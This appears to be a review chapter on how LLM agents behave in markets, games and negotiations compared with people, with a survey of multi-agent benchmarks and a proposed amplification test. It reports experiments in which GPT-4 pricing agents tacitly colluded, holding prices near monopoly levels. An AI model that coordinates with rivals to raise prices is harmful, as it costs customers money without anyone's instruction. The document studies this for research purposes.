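Sellers who set prices repeatedly can earn more by keeping them high, as in the earlier two-firm game when both charge High. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether LLM agents would do this without being told to. Two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each could see both prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, but the agents weren't given the demand formula and couldn't communicate.

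With a unit cost of $1, the formula gives a one-round Nash equilibrium in which each firm charges about $1.47 and earns about $22 per round. If both charge $1.92, the price that a monopolist owning both firms would choose, each earns about $34. Either could then earn about $41 by cutting its price to $1.66, but only until the other firm reacts.

The main experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Every agent's instructions made long-run profit the top priority and suggested exploring different pricing strategies. One version of the prompt then repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither version suggested cooperating with the competitor.

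Both versions led to prices above the Nash equilibrium over 21 runs each. Prices were substantially higher with the version that repeated the profit goal, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked agents with this version whether a lower price would bring more sales, they consistently said yes, so the sentence about undercutting changed prices without giving agents new information.

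The agents' reasoning about price wars explains part of the result. Agents whose prompt repeated the profit goal wrote about avoiding price wars more often, though explicit mentions were rare with either prompt. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. The agent set a substantially higher price than it had without the sentence.

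The agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did and then gradually return to high prices, which is how firms can sustain high prices in economic theory. The prompt that repeated the profit goal changed how much the agents charged and also made this response stronger and longer-lasting. A test against one fixed rival price could miss such a difference in how agents respond, as the earlier example with slopes of 0.5 and 0.75 showed.

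The main findings also held when the two agents ran on different algorithms and when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

It is harder to say whether people would have kept prices lower. Human groups eventually reached the Nash equilibrium in Fehr and Tyran's pricing games, even when prices were complements. But those groups had four members and worked from payoff tables, while the LLM agents were in pairs and had to learn about demand by trying out prices. Fish and colleagues compare their agents with the human managers studied by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024). Managers with lower cognitive skills set lower prices and got into more price wars, while those with higher skills preferred to keep prices high. The size of the gap between an LLM agent and a person could therefore depend on the person.

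No people played the same game, so researchers can't use the experiment to calculate an amplification factor for replacing people with AI agents, but they could calculate one for changing the prompt. They could rewind a run, give both versions of the prompt the same history, including the rival's past prices, and compare the next price each produces. The factor would be the difference in final prices divided by the difference in next prices. The same method would work with people if they took over from an agent at the same point in the game.

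### A game in which the past should not matter

All these markets give agents a record of past rounds, and it is reasonable to learn from it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, used a game in which, according to theory, the record should make no difference. Each of 50 GPT-5 agents decides whether to join something, such as a conference, whose value rises with the number of people who attend. An agent joins if

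own value + β × (expected number of participants) − price

is at least zero. The agents' own values run from 0 to 49, and β (a different quantity from the trend coefficient) measures how much each additional participant is worth to the others.

In equilibrium, everyone correctly predicts the turnout. If the expected turnout rises by one, the number of agents who want to join rises by β, so β is the feedback slope of this game. Ignoring rounding, the equilibrium turnout is (50 − price)/(1 − β). A $1 price cut therefore attracts about 1.3 more participants when β is 0.25, and 4 more when it is 0.75. Past prices and turnouts do not affect the equilibrium.

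Without any history, the agents' forecasts typically missed the equilibrium turnout by 6.7 participants at the lower β and by 14.0 at the higher one. They expected too few participants when the price was low and too many when it was high, as if they underestimated how much feedback would increase the effect of a price change. The error doubled because the agents were worse at predicting the effects of feedback when it was stronger. This is not amplification in Hadfield and Koh's sense, because the agents had not yet reacted to each other.

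Liu and colleagues then ran the game over six rounds with changing prices and let the agents see either a short or a long record of earlier rounds. The table gives the typical error in participants.

| Price over the six rounds | β = 0.25, short record | β = 0.25, long record | β = 0.75, short record | β = 0.75, long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Rises steadily | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
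| Zigzags, with shrinking swings | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Zigzags, with growing swings | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

A long history helped in every case, especially when prices moved steadily in one direction. A short history was often worse than none, and it more than doubled the error when prices zigzagged and β was 0.25. The agents seem to have relied on the last turnout even after a price jump, when it is a poor predictor.

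The experiment had no human participants, so it measured only how far AI agents were from theory. Human players might also rely on the previous round's turnout, in which case the gap between them and GPT-5 could be small. The errors are also in the agents' forecasts, not in how many joined. Calculating an amplification factor would require the actual turnout in human and AI groups, and individual forecasts from people who had seen the same prices and the same record of past rounds.

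## How people change their behaviour when they face AI agents

When people and AI agents share a market, people respond to what they expect the agents to do, which can change the outcome even if the agents behave exactly as people would. In the earlier pricing game, a person charges High 20% of the time plus half the rival's share of High prices, so two people settle at 40%. Suppose an AI agent follows the same rule, but a person who knows the rival is a machine trusts it less and replaces the 20% in their own rule with 10%. The person then settles at 27% and the agent, which reacts to the person, at 33%. The average falls from 40% to 30% only because the person treats a machine differently.

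The amplification factor can't describe this change, because calculating it would mean dividing 10 points by zero. The formula for a minority of different agents would predict no change, since it treats everyone else's response rule as fixed. Beliefs can also affect a market with hardly any AI agents, because everyone who suspects that agents are present may act differently.

### A guessing game against two chatbots

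In April 2024, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes of the University of Edinburgh tested whether people play differently against AI agents (*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*). Seventy-two students played the two-thirds version of the guessing game in groups of three, for a prize of £3. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and learned the results only at the end.

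The students averaged 29 against people and 23 against the LLMs. Half chose a lower number against the LLMs, by 18 points on average, while just over a third chose a higher one, by 7 points. The number of students who chose 0, the Nash equilibrium, rose from 3 against people to 11 against the LLMs. Six of the 11 said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0, so that all three players would share the prize.

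Both expectations were wrong, because each model had named 50. Against two guesses of 50, every number from 0 to 49 wins the £3, so students who misjudged the models lost no money and would not have learned of their mistake from their winnings. The models' guesses raised the group average, but people's beliefs about the models led them to guess lower, which reduced it.

Everyone played against people first, so part of the drop may come from having had more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first task. Without that session's 18 students, the difference in averages shrinks to 4 points and could be due to chance. The share choosing 0 still rises from 6% to 17%, though this result is borderline. The results also reflect what students in 2024 thought of two chatbots, and people who have since used much better models may have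 different expectations.

### Separating beliefs from behaviour

The students never saw the LLMs' guesses before choosing, so they could respond only to what they believed about the LLMs. In a repeated game, people also react to what the agents do. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary the agents' behaviour and people's information independently.

*Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) studied 309 participants in markets of three sellers. In every round, each seller charged a high or a low price, and joint profits were greatest if all three charged the high price. In some markets, a simple algorithm replaced one of the people. It charged the high price in the first round. In each later round, its probability of charging the high price equalled the share of its two rivals who had charged it in the previous round. Some participants knew whether their market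 had an algorithm, while others knew only that there was a 50% chance of one. The table shows the share of high prices in the last of three repeated games, excluding the opening and closing rounds.

| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| There was a 50% chance of an algorithm | 22% | 51% |
| Whether there was an algorithm | 28% | 38% |

In the top row, everyone had the same information, so the difference of 29 points comes from the algorithm's actual pricing. The algorithm copies its rivals, so it charges the high price about as often as they do. The two people must therefore also have charged it about half the time, more than twice as often as people in the all-human markets, which means the algorithm's own high prices explain only part of the difference.

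Conditions in the same column differ only in the information people had. People charged more when they knew that all their rivals were human, and less when they knew that one was an algorithm, as we would expect if people think algorithms undercut them. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only four sessions in each of the four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

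The participants' guesses also suggest some distrust of algorithms. At the end, those who didn't know whether their markets had included an algorithm estimated the probability that they had. The average estimate was 58% in all-human markets and 46% in markets with an algorithm. Participants seem to have taken failed cooperation as a sign of an algorithm, even though the algorithm made cooperation more likely.

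Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, tested whether people trade differently when they believe an algorithm might be in the market. Groups of six men traded a share whose fundamental value started at 360 and fell by 24 each round. Everyone first saw a word cloud showing how earlier participants expected a trading algorithm to behave. Twelve groups were then told that all their traders were human, and twelve others that an algorithm might be among them. None of these 24 markets contained an algorithm, yet bubbles were clearly smaller when people thought there might be one. A further twelve markets did contain an algorithm, so that it was true to tell participants they might face one.

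Farjam and Kirchkamp could only speculate about the reason. Traders may have expected an algorithm to be more rational than a human, which would make it riskier to buy at an inflated price in the hope of reselling. They may also have found trading against a computer less exciting. If the first explanation is right, the effect may not last. Several LLMs produced bubbles in every market where they traded without humans, and people might learn this from experience.

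In an earlier asset-market experiment by Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa, one person traded with five computers, and no bubbles formed. The person knew that the computers would always trade at the fundamental value. Farjam and Kirchkamp point out that, with this design, the result could come from the computers' trades or from what the person knew about them.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* varies the agents' behaviour while keeping their label the same. In each of ten rounds, people exchanged messages with a new partner, knowing whether it was a person or a machine, and then chose whether to cooperate. They cooperated with fair LLM agents about as often as with people. They cooperated less often with selfish agents and with agents designed to be cooperative, even though the cooperative agents were more generous than people. The researchers also ran a version without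 labels, so the effect of the label itself can be measured.

The label may matter more in other games. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compared the choices people made with AI and human partners in five games, including a trust game and an ultimatum game. In all five, people facing AI made choices that reduced payoffs.

Some of these reactions may depend on who receives the machine's earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reports that people mostly stopped caring about their partner's payoff when nobody received it or when it went to the machine. If nobody receives the machine's earnings in an experiment, researchers could therefore mistake participants' indifference to its payoff for a belief about how AI behaves. Normann and Sternberg avoided this problem by giving the algorithm's earnings to a participant who made no decisions,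 as did Farjam and Kirchkamp.

### When sellers can choose the algorithm

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which players were machines. *Algorithmic and human collusion* (2021) varied how many sellers used a pricing algorithm that had learned to keep prices high. With two sellers, prices rose or stayed level as the number of algorithms increased. With three sellers, the algorithms weakened competition if most sellers used the algorithm and the human sellers were inexperienced.

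In real markets, firms choose whether to use such software. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), Normann, Rulié and colleagues put 300 participants in the same kind of two-seller market. One group set its own prices. Another could hand over all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each of five repeated games, and a third could take the algorithm's advice but override it. The algorithm charges the monopoly price of 4 as long as its rival does. If the rival charges less, the algorithm drops its price to 1 and returns to 4 once both have charged 1.

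Two copies of this algorithm would keep the price at 4 and earn 120 each per round. If a person charges 3 against it, they win the whole market and earn 180. If both then charge 1 in the next round, each earns 30. Someone who keeps repeating this averages 105 per round, while the algorithm's owner averages only 15. The person loses little by undercutting, but the owner has a strong reason to stop using the algorithm.

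Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the pricing algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could override it, but adoption declined over time. In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could hand over all pricing. By the fifth, prices were significantly lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. An all-algorithm market would have had higher prices than an all-human one, so comparing only those two would have suggested that access to the algorithm raises prices, when prices ended up lower.

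### Auctions in which LLMs bid too much

In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to everyone, but the bidders have to estimate its value. The highest bidder has usually overestimated it. Many people fail to allow for this and bid so much that they lose money when they win, which is known as the winner's curse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a theoretical paper on such mistakes, describes the effect as robust in laboratory experiments.

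Suppose the object is worth $100 and each bidder's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from $80 to $120. The highest of four estimates is $112 on average, and the highest of seven is $115. If everyone bids their own estimate, the winner loses an average of $12 with four bidders and $15 with seven. In the Nash equilibrium, assuming bidders know nothing else about the value, everyone deducts the full $20 from their estimate. With four bidders, the winner then makes $8 on average.

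Like people, LLMs bid too much in auctions where the highest bidder pays their own bid. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), the winning LLM's average loss grew from 2.54 with four bidders to 5.55 with seven.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026) examined how such bidding affects the other participants. Its ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents bid less than their estimates, but when values were high they did not deduct enough and suffered from the winner's curse. When values were low, they made little allowance for the possibility that their estimates were too low. Feedback from earlier auctions reduced the problem. The study concludes that the Nash equilibrium bid may no longer be the best response to LLM opponents, especially if they bid aggressively. It finds that this problem grows with the number of bidders and with uncertainty about the value.

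In these auctions, simulated agents and agents programmed to bid at the equilibrium stood in for the human bidders. The study can show how a given strategy performs against LLMs, but not how people would bid once they knew their rivals were LLMs. People overbid too, so an auction with LLMs would not necessarily be further from equilibrium than one without them.

How much the best response changes also depends on the form of the overbidding. In the $100 example, suppose three rivals deduct only $5 from their estimates. The fourth bidder still does best by deducting $20, as in equilibrium, but earns an average of about 19 cents per auction instead of $2, which might persuade careful bidders to stay away. The best bid would change only if the overbidding were less regular, for example if LLMs overbid more at high values than at low ones.

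### Instructions that carry human differences

People also have AI agents act for them. In *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, participants wrote instructions for agents that negotiated the sale of a used Toyota Camry with other participants' agents. Each person wrote one set of instructions for a buyer and one for a seller, and could run trial negotiations before submitting them. Without a deal, the seller would get $18,000 by trading the car in and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so an agreement gave them $4,000 to share. Participants' bonuses rose with the amount their agents secured. Other pairs of people negotiated over the same car themselves.

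Although everyone had the same goal, the outcomes of the agents' negotiations were, if anything, more dispersed than those between people. An LLM's randomness produces some variation even with identical instructions, but the text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation in outcomes. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote them explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about those people. The writers' gender and personality predicted how well their agents did, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Imas and colleagues found that people differ considerably in "machine fluency", their term for the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue one's goal.

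*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) also found that instructions affect outcomes. In a competition with more than 120,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts people had written, warm agents reached deals more often. When they made a deal, warm agents got less of the value and dominant agents got more.

This seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that copies of one model behave almost identically, but in those tests every copy usually had the same prompt. AI agents might make a market more uniform if most people accept the default instructions, but not necessarily if people write their own. A car negotiation also leaves more room for variety than a forecasting task, because any price between $18,000 and $22,000 benefits both sides, while a forecasting task has one right answer.

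A wide spread of outcomes also does not rule out a shared error, as the example of the overpaying AI shoppers showed. *Agentic Interactions* is evidence against uniform outcomes, but it does not establish whether the agents' errors cancel out.

People's results can also differ because they use different models. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference to their results. But the model affected prices in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents traded for volunteers who had described what they wanted to buy and sell. Practical Ecommerce reports that sellers with the stronger Opus model received $3.64 more on average for the same item than those with the weaker Haiku.

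### Bots that improve cooperation

People's reactions to automated agents can also make a group better off. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had 1,024 people play a public goods game in 64 networks and added bots to some of them. The most successful bots intervened in people's choice of partners, using only information about their own part of the network. In those networks, the cooperation rate rose from 60% at the start to 79% at the end, instead of declining as it usually does.

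These bots followed simple rules that researchers had written for the purpose, so an ordinary LLM agent might not have the same effect. But the result does show that an agent can do more for cooperation by changing who interacts with whom than by setting a good example. A test that measures only an agent's generosity would miss this kind of influence.

*Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* reports that bots that shared less can benefit people, based on an experiment with 496 participants. The researchers then ran 32 more networks with another 128 people and labelled each bot. The bots' rules stayed the same, so any change would have come from people knowing they were bots. With bots that reciprocated, average wealth was 248 with the labels and 228 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were about equally satisfied with and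 without the labels.

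## What existing multi-agent benchmarks measure

Hadfield and Koh cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, for their remark that few benchmarks cover interacting AI agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote that "today's AI systems are developed and tested in isolation", even though they will soon interact with one another. Hadfield advised on the report, including the part about evaluation, so it isn't independent support for the remark.

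Hammond and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, AI developers ran security tests on the most advanced models only one at a time. They worried that agents with the same goal might fail to coordinate, that agents with different goals might end up in conflict, and that agents that should compete might collude. They also warned that minor changes to a network's agents or to the connections between them can dramatically change how the whole group behaves. This is close to Hadfield and Koh's claim about magnification.

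Better multi-agent tests face several obstacles. They share the problems of single-agent tests, such as models having already seen the test material in training. Researchers are still working out how interacting agents would cause harm, so it isn't clear what to test for. Developers would also have to test their agents together, which they may be reluctant to do for commercial reasons.

### How many tests there are

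The literal claim that few multi-agent benchmarks exist is hard to defend. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) classifies the environments in around 110 papers from 2023 to 2025 that evaluate systems of several LLMs. A 2025 literature search still found 32 benchmarks under a stricter definition, which requires a set structure in which distinct LLM agents interact.

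Of the 32 papers in the stricter count, 26 covered failures to coordinate, about half covered conflict, and only five covered collusion. All five used party games or word games, such as Avalon, in which players belong to secret teams. These games reward deception, so they can show whether agents can conspire when the rules call for it, but not whether they would conspire when setting prices. Most of the dangers that developers test for in single models, such as help with cyberattacks, had no multi-agent test.

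The search probably missed some relevant work. It used terms like "benchmark" and "evaluation", and its list of collusion tests doesn't include the pricing experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. More tests have appeared since the search. *Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. *MASBench* (October 2026) covers collaboration in reasoning, scheduling and game tasks when agents can see only part of the situation.

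Most multi-agent tests were built for other purposes, so even a long list of them does little to settle Hadfield and Koh's claim. Testing it requires agents that interact and people who did the same task. The test has to record what the agents do as well as what they earn, and it should vary the group's size and mix of agents.

### Teams with a job to do

Many multi-agent benchmarks measure how well a team of agents completes a task. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts LLM agents into six scenarios. In four of them, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building something in Minecraft, finding the cause of a database fault, or writing software. The agents have conflicting goals in the other two, a negotiation and a game of Werewolf, in which a hidden group of players deceives the rest.

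Each team receives a task score for its results and a coordination score, which another LLM assigns by rating the team's communication and planning. A team rated highly for coordination may still get almost nothing done. In Minecraft, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B had the best coordination score of the five models, 75 out of 100, but a task score of 0.2. GPT-4o mini had the best task score, 33.6, and a coordination score of 61.5.

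Zhu and colleagues also varied how the agents were connected. In the research scenario, teams whose members could talk to one another directly did best, and teams organised as a hierarchy of planners did worst. Another test compared one, three, five and seven agents. The coordination score rose markedly from one agent to three, but a measure of individual contributions fell as teams grew.

That fall may simply reflect agents dividing the work. The measure takes the share of the task's milestones that each agent contributed to and averages it over the team. An agent that completes every milestone alone scores 100%, but a team of seven that completes them all, with one agent working on each milestone, scores 14%.

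MultiAgentBench looks at behaviour as well as results, but it has an LLM rate a team's planning, which doesn't measure how the team's choices differ from people's. Zhu and colleagues checked the ratings against human judgement, but they compared the models only with one another, not with teams of people. They acknowledge that the competitive scenarios don't fully capture repeated strategic play, negotiations among many parties, or chance. In the markets described earlier, repeated play allowed small differences to build up.

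### A pricing test with no right answer

A benchmark needs a standard for a good result, which is hard to set when agents compete. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its three benchmarks by testing one agent at a time. Over 100 rounds, the agent buys equipment, assigns workers to tasks or sets prices, and has to learn by trial and error how its environment works. Because the researchers designed the environments, they know the best possible result and can score an agent by how close it comes. Newer models generally do better. On the hardest scheduling problems, however, a simple rule that fixes one randomly chosen conflict at a time scored 76 out of 100, more than any LLM except GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

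Fish and colleagues decided against a benchmark for competing sellers because two agents that keep prices high have cooperated successfully at their customers' expense, and it's unclear whether that deserves a high score or a low one. Scoring each agent against the best response to its rival's current price wouldn't work either, because a seller that refrains from undercutting may earn more in the long run. Some existing tests of LLMs in games treat rational play as good performance and others treat cooperation that way, but an agent that cares only about its own payoff can't satisfy both in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

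They instead created a "litmus test", which places a model on a scale between two aims without ranking either above the other. In the pricing version, two agents running on the same model compete for 300 rounds in the market from the earlier collusion experiment. A model scores 0 if the average price over the last 50 rounds is at or below the one-round Nash equilibrium price, and 1 if it reaches the monopoly price. The model also sets prices in three trials without a rival, which test its competence.

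| Model | Trials without a rival in which it found the best price | Pricing score with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 of 3 | 0.04 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3 of 3 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 3 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 of 3 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 3 | 0.71 |

In the version of the market where the Nash price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92, GPT-5's score corresponds to a price of roughly $1.49 and GPT-4o's to $1.79.

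Five of the seven models found the best price every time they had no rival. That test alone would have given a company no reason to prefer one of the five to another, yet their scores in pairs ranged from 0.04 to 0.71. This is good evidence that single-agent tests can miss what happens in a market. It isn't evidence that interaction magnified a small difference, because the five models may already have differed a lot in how they respond to a rival, which a test without one can't measure.

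The pricing scores also depend on how the agents are set up. The earlier collusion experiment, which ran GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort and different agent software, found more collusion than this test did with GPT-5 at its default setting. Scores varied between runs of the same model too, with a standard deviation of 0.27 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-5.

The litmus test had no human participants, so it doesn't show where human sellers would fall on its scale, which runs between two theoretical prices. If pairs of people scored 0.4 in this market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be the most human-like model, and GPT-5, which is almost exactly at the Nash equilibrium, would be one of the least human-like.

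### Groups of agents compared with groups of people

Some benchmarks have the opposite limitation, with plenty of human data but no interaction. *SimBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets to compare 45 LLMs with people. It tests how well a model reproduces the distribution of a group's answers, but doesn't treat the group's members as players who react to one another. Even the best models had limited success, though larger ones did better.

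*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduces SILICA, the benchmark that comes closest to testing Hadfield and Koh's claim. In 9,115 runs, interacting agents built on twelve small open-weight models played games including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, bargaining games and the naming game. Bin Tareaf compared the results with published human figures and decided before the first run how large a difference would still count as a match.

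In the public goods game, groups of four agents played for ten rounds. People typically contribute about half of what they have in the first round and about 15% in the last. Eight of the eleven models with enough data came within ten percentage points of people in the first round, but none did in the last. The table shows six of the eleven.

| Players | First-round contribution | Last-round contribution | First-round difference from people | Last-round difference from people |
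|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% | 0 points | +84 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% | +5 | +82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57% | 79% | +7 | +64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 50% | 0 | +35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | +50 | +85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 0% | −35 | −15 |

Agents that start out almost indistinguishable from people end up giving several times as much, which looks like what Hadfield and Koh describe. But dividing 82 by 5 for Llama would not produce an amplification factor, because players make their first contribution before they see anyone else's, so that contribution doesn't show how they react to others.

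A small difference in reactions could be enough, though. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that imitates people who cooperate if others do. Its contributions started at 48% and fell to 7%, much like people's. Contributions would fall by about as much in a group where everyone gave 81% of the previous round's average, but would stay at 48% if everyone matched the average exactly. When their partners give 48%, these two kinds of player differ by 9 percentage points. After ten rounds among their own kind, they differ by 41, about 4.5 times as much. The calculation is only an illustration, and the real models may have reacted quite differently from people. SILICA's results are compatible with either explanation.

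In human experiments, players usually contribute more when they can punish one another by paying to reduce each other's earnings. Among the AI agents, the same option lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by up to 53 percentage points. The agents did punish one another, and contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment. An economist who used these agents to predict the effect of introducing fines could therefore get the direction wrong.

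In the other games, few of the models' results matched human ones. People cooperate in 20 to 50% of rounds across studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two of the models cooperated in at most 7% of rounds, and the other ten in at least 73%. In the ultimatum game, only one model's average offer matched the human average. Similarity in one game also didn't carry over to another. Qwen3 32B came closest to people in a game that tests how many steps ahead players reason, but it cooperated in 95% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds.

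Some of these differences depend on details that shouldn't matter. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Most such changes of presentation had little effect, and only 8 of 71 comparisons showed a significant shift. Changes to what the agents were told, such as giving them a selfish personality or asking them to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. Some measures are more stable. Fish and colleagues found that their measure of a model's patience barely changed when they gave the user 36 different names.

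SILICA's human figures are averages from earlier studies, mostly of students in Europe, North America and Israel, rather than data from people who played under exactly the same rules as the agents. The models are also much weaker than current frontier systems, so the results can't show how those systems would behave. Bin Tareaf concludes that such groups support exploratory claims at most.

### Whether interaction caused the outcome

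When a group of agents does something unexpected, it's not always clear that their interaction caused it. La Malfa and colleagues criticise the literature on LLM groups for making claims about emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises only from the interaction of many agents, without benchmarks that define or measure it. They argue that most of the results are descriptions, which can make chance or a model's mistakes look like coordination.

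They also doubt that many of these systems deserve to be called multi-agent. Developers usually train LLMs to answer users, not to deal with one another, and then script the agents' roles through prompts. Some supposed teams do little more than take a majority vote among separate answers. Their good results may come entirely from averaging rather than from social behaviour.

This criticism applies more to some of the work described so far than to the rest. Researchers can precisely define and measure the outcomes of the naming games and laboratory markets, but these experiments are very simple. It's much harder to say in advance what to measure in a simulated town or company.

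SILICA shows that a precise measure can still mislead. In its naming game, six of the twelve models reached agreement at 50 meetings, the earliest point the test could detect. For the five whose full records survived, the agents matched in each of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents were recalling an answer rather than negotiating, but they had all seen the same names in the same order. When each agent received its own random order, these five models still reached agreement, but they had to negotiate and needed 75 to 129 meetings.

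Models may also recognise famous experiments. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that LLM groups that appear to behave socially could be repeating studies in their training data. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the payoffs so that the well-known result was no longer profitable. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating always paid more, Qwen3 32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, but in this version defecting reduced the player's payoff.

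Bin Tareaf found a similar result in the ultimatum game. Every model received the same fixed set of offers, first under the usual rules and then in a version where rejecting an offer earned the responder 40 points. A payoff-maximising responder would reject any offer below 40 in the second version. Only one model did so consistently, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Qwen3 8B accepted all 540 offers across both versions, including offers of 10 points when rejecting them would have earned it 40. A group of such agents might look generous or submissive when its members are not responding to the payoffs.

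### Fixed tasks and open-ended systems

Another objection is that no fixed task can capture what many agents will do over a long time. A benchmark designer has to decide beforehand what counts as success, but the most important effects of a large population may be ones nobody thought to score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their own tasks have well-defined goals, which real applications often lack. Hammond and colleagues recommend more open-ended simulations and studies of how well these match real deployments.

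Fish and colleagues argue for simple tests. In their artificial markets, they can calculate the best action in every round, so they know how much an agent loses and when a test has become too easy. They contrast this with Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Vending-Bench is more realistic but has no defined maximum score. They can also generate harder versions of their own tasks without paying experts to write new questions.

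Simple tests also make it easier to check Hadfield and Koh's claim, because researchers need to put AI agents and people through the same task many times to compare them. Students can play fifty rounds of a pricing game in a two-hour laboratory session, but they can't simulate a year of running a company in that time. A simple market can show whether amplification happens and how it works, but not how large the effect will be in the economy, where firms change their products, customers leave and new agents arrive.

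### What is scarce

The table compares the tests on the points that matter for the claim. EconEvals has two rows because its benchmarks and its pricing test are very different.

| Test | Do agents interact? | Human comparison | What it measures | Group size | Mix of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiAgentBench | Yes | None | Task results and rated teamwork | 1 to 7 in one scenario | One model at a time |
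| EconEvals benchmarks | No | None | Closeness to the best result | 1 | – |
| EconEvals pricing test | Yes | None | Prices | 2 | One model at a time |
| SimBench | No | Yes | Distribution of answers | – | – |
| SILICA | Yes | Averages from earlier studies | Choices over time | Varied in some tests | One model at a time, plus stubborn agents in the naming game |

Some benchmarks do test mixed groups. Melting Pot, a test suite DeepMind released before LLM agents became common, and a 2024 contest based on DeepMind's Concordia software both place agents with unfamiliar partners. But those partners are also AI agents, so the tests measure cooperation among machines and can't show what changes when agents replace people.

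Tests in which several AI agents interact are no longer scarce, and arguably weren't in 2025, but no benchmark yet connects how one agent differs from one person to how a group of agents differs from a group of people. Making that connection requires testing both people and agents individually, with fixed partners, and in groups. SILICA has results for groups of agents and approximate figures for groups of people, and its fixed offers in the ultimatum game are the right kind of individual test. But it has no data on people facing those same offers under both sets of rules, and no equivalent test for the public goods game, where the groups diverged most.

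The laboratory markets are better matched to human experiments than any of these benchmarks, but most of the markets also don't compare individual agents with individual people. Hadfield and Koh are therefore right that there is a gap in the evidence. Counting multi-agent benchmarks is a poor way to find it, because developers could publish many more tests of how well agents work in teams without making it easier to tell whether small differences from human behaviour grow.

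## How to test for amplification

The experiments described so far contain nearly all the parts of a test of Hadfield and Koh's claim, but none of them combines the parts. The design below is a proposal assembled from these existing methods, not an experiment that anyone has run. It uses the forecasting market as its example, because researchers can choose the feedback slope λ there by changing one number in the price rule:

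price = 60 + λ × (average forecast − 60)

With λ at 20/21 this is the positive-feedback market of Heemeijer and colleagues, and with λ at −20/21 it is their negative-feedback market.

### The design step by step

1. Write one set of rules for everyone. People and AI agents get the same instructions, price records and payment rule. The researchers choose the outcome in advance, for example the average forecast over the last ten rounds.
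2. Test people and AI agents one at a time against the same programmed opponents, as Fehr and Tyran did with people. Each participant faces several price histories, some level and some rising, because a gap that is zero in one may be large in another.
3. Fit a forecasting rule to each kind of player, put the rules into the price equation, and write down what groups of each kind should do.
4. Run all-human, all-AI and mixed groups. Some people in the mixed groups know that AI agents are present, and others know only that they might be.
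5. Repeat the group tests with other feedback slopes, group sizes and shares of AI agents.
6. Report the behavioural gap, the group difference and the amplification factor, each with a confidence interval.

If the groups behave as predicted from the individual rules in step 3, feedback is enough to explain the difference between them. If they don't, the players probably changed how they played once they were in a group, because they learned something or formed beliefs about the others.

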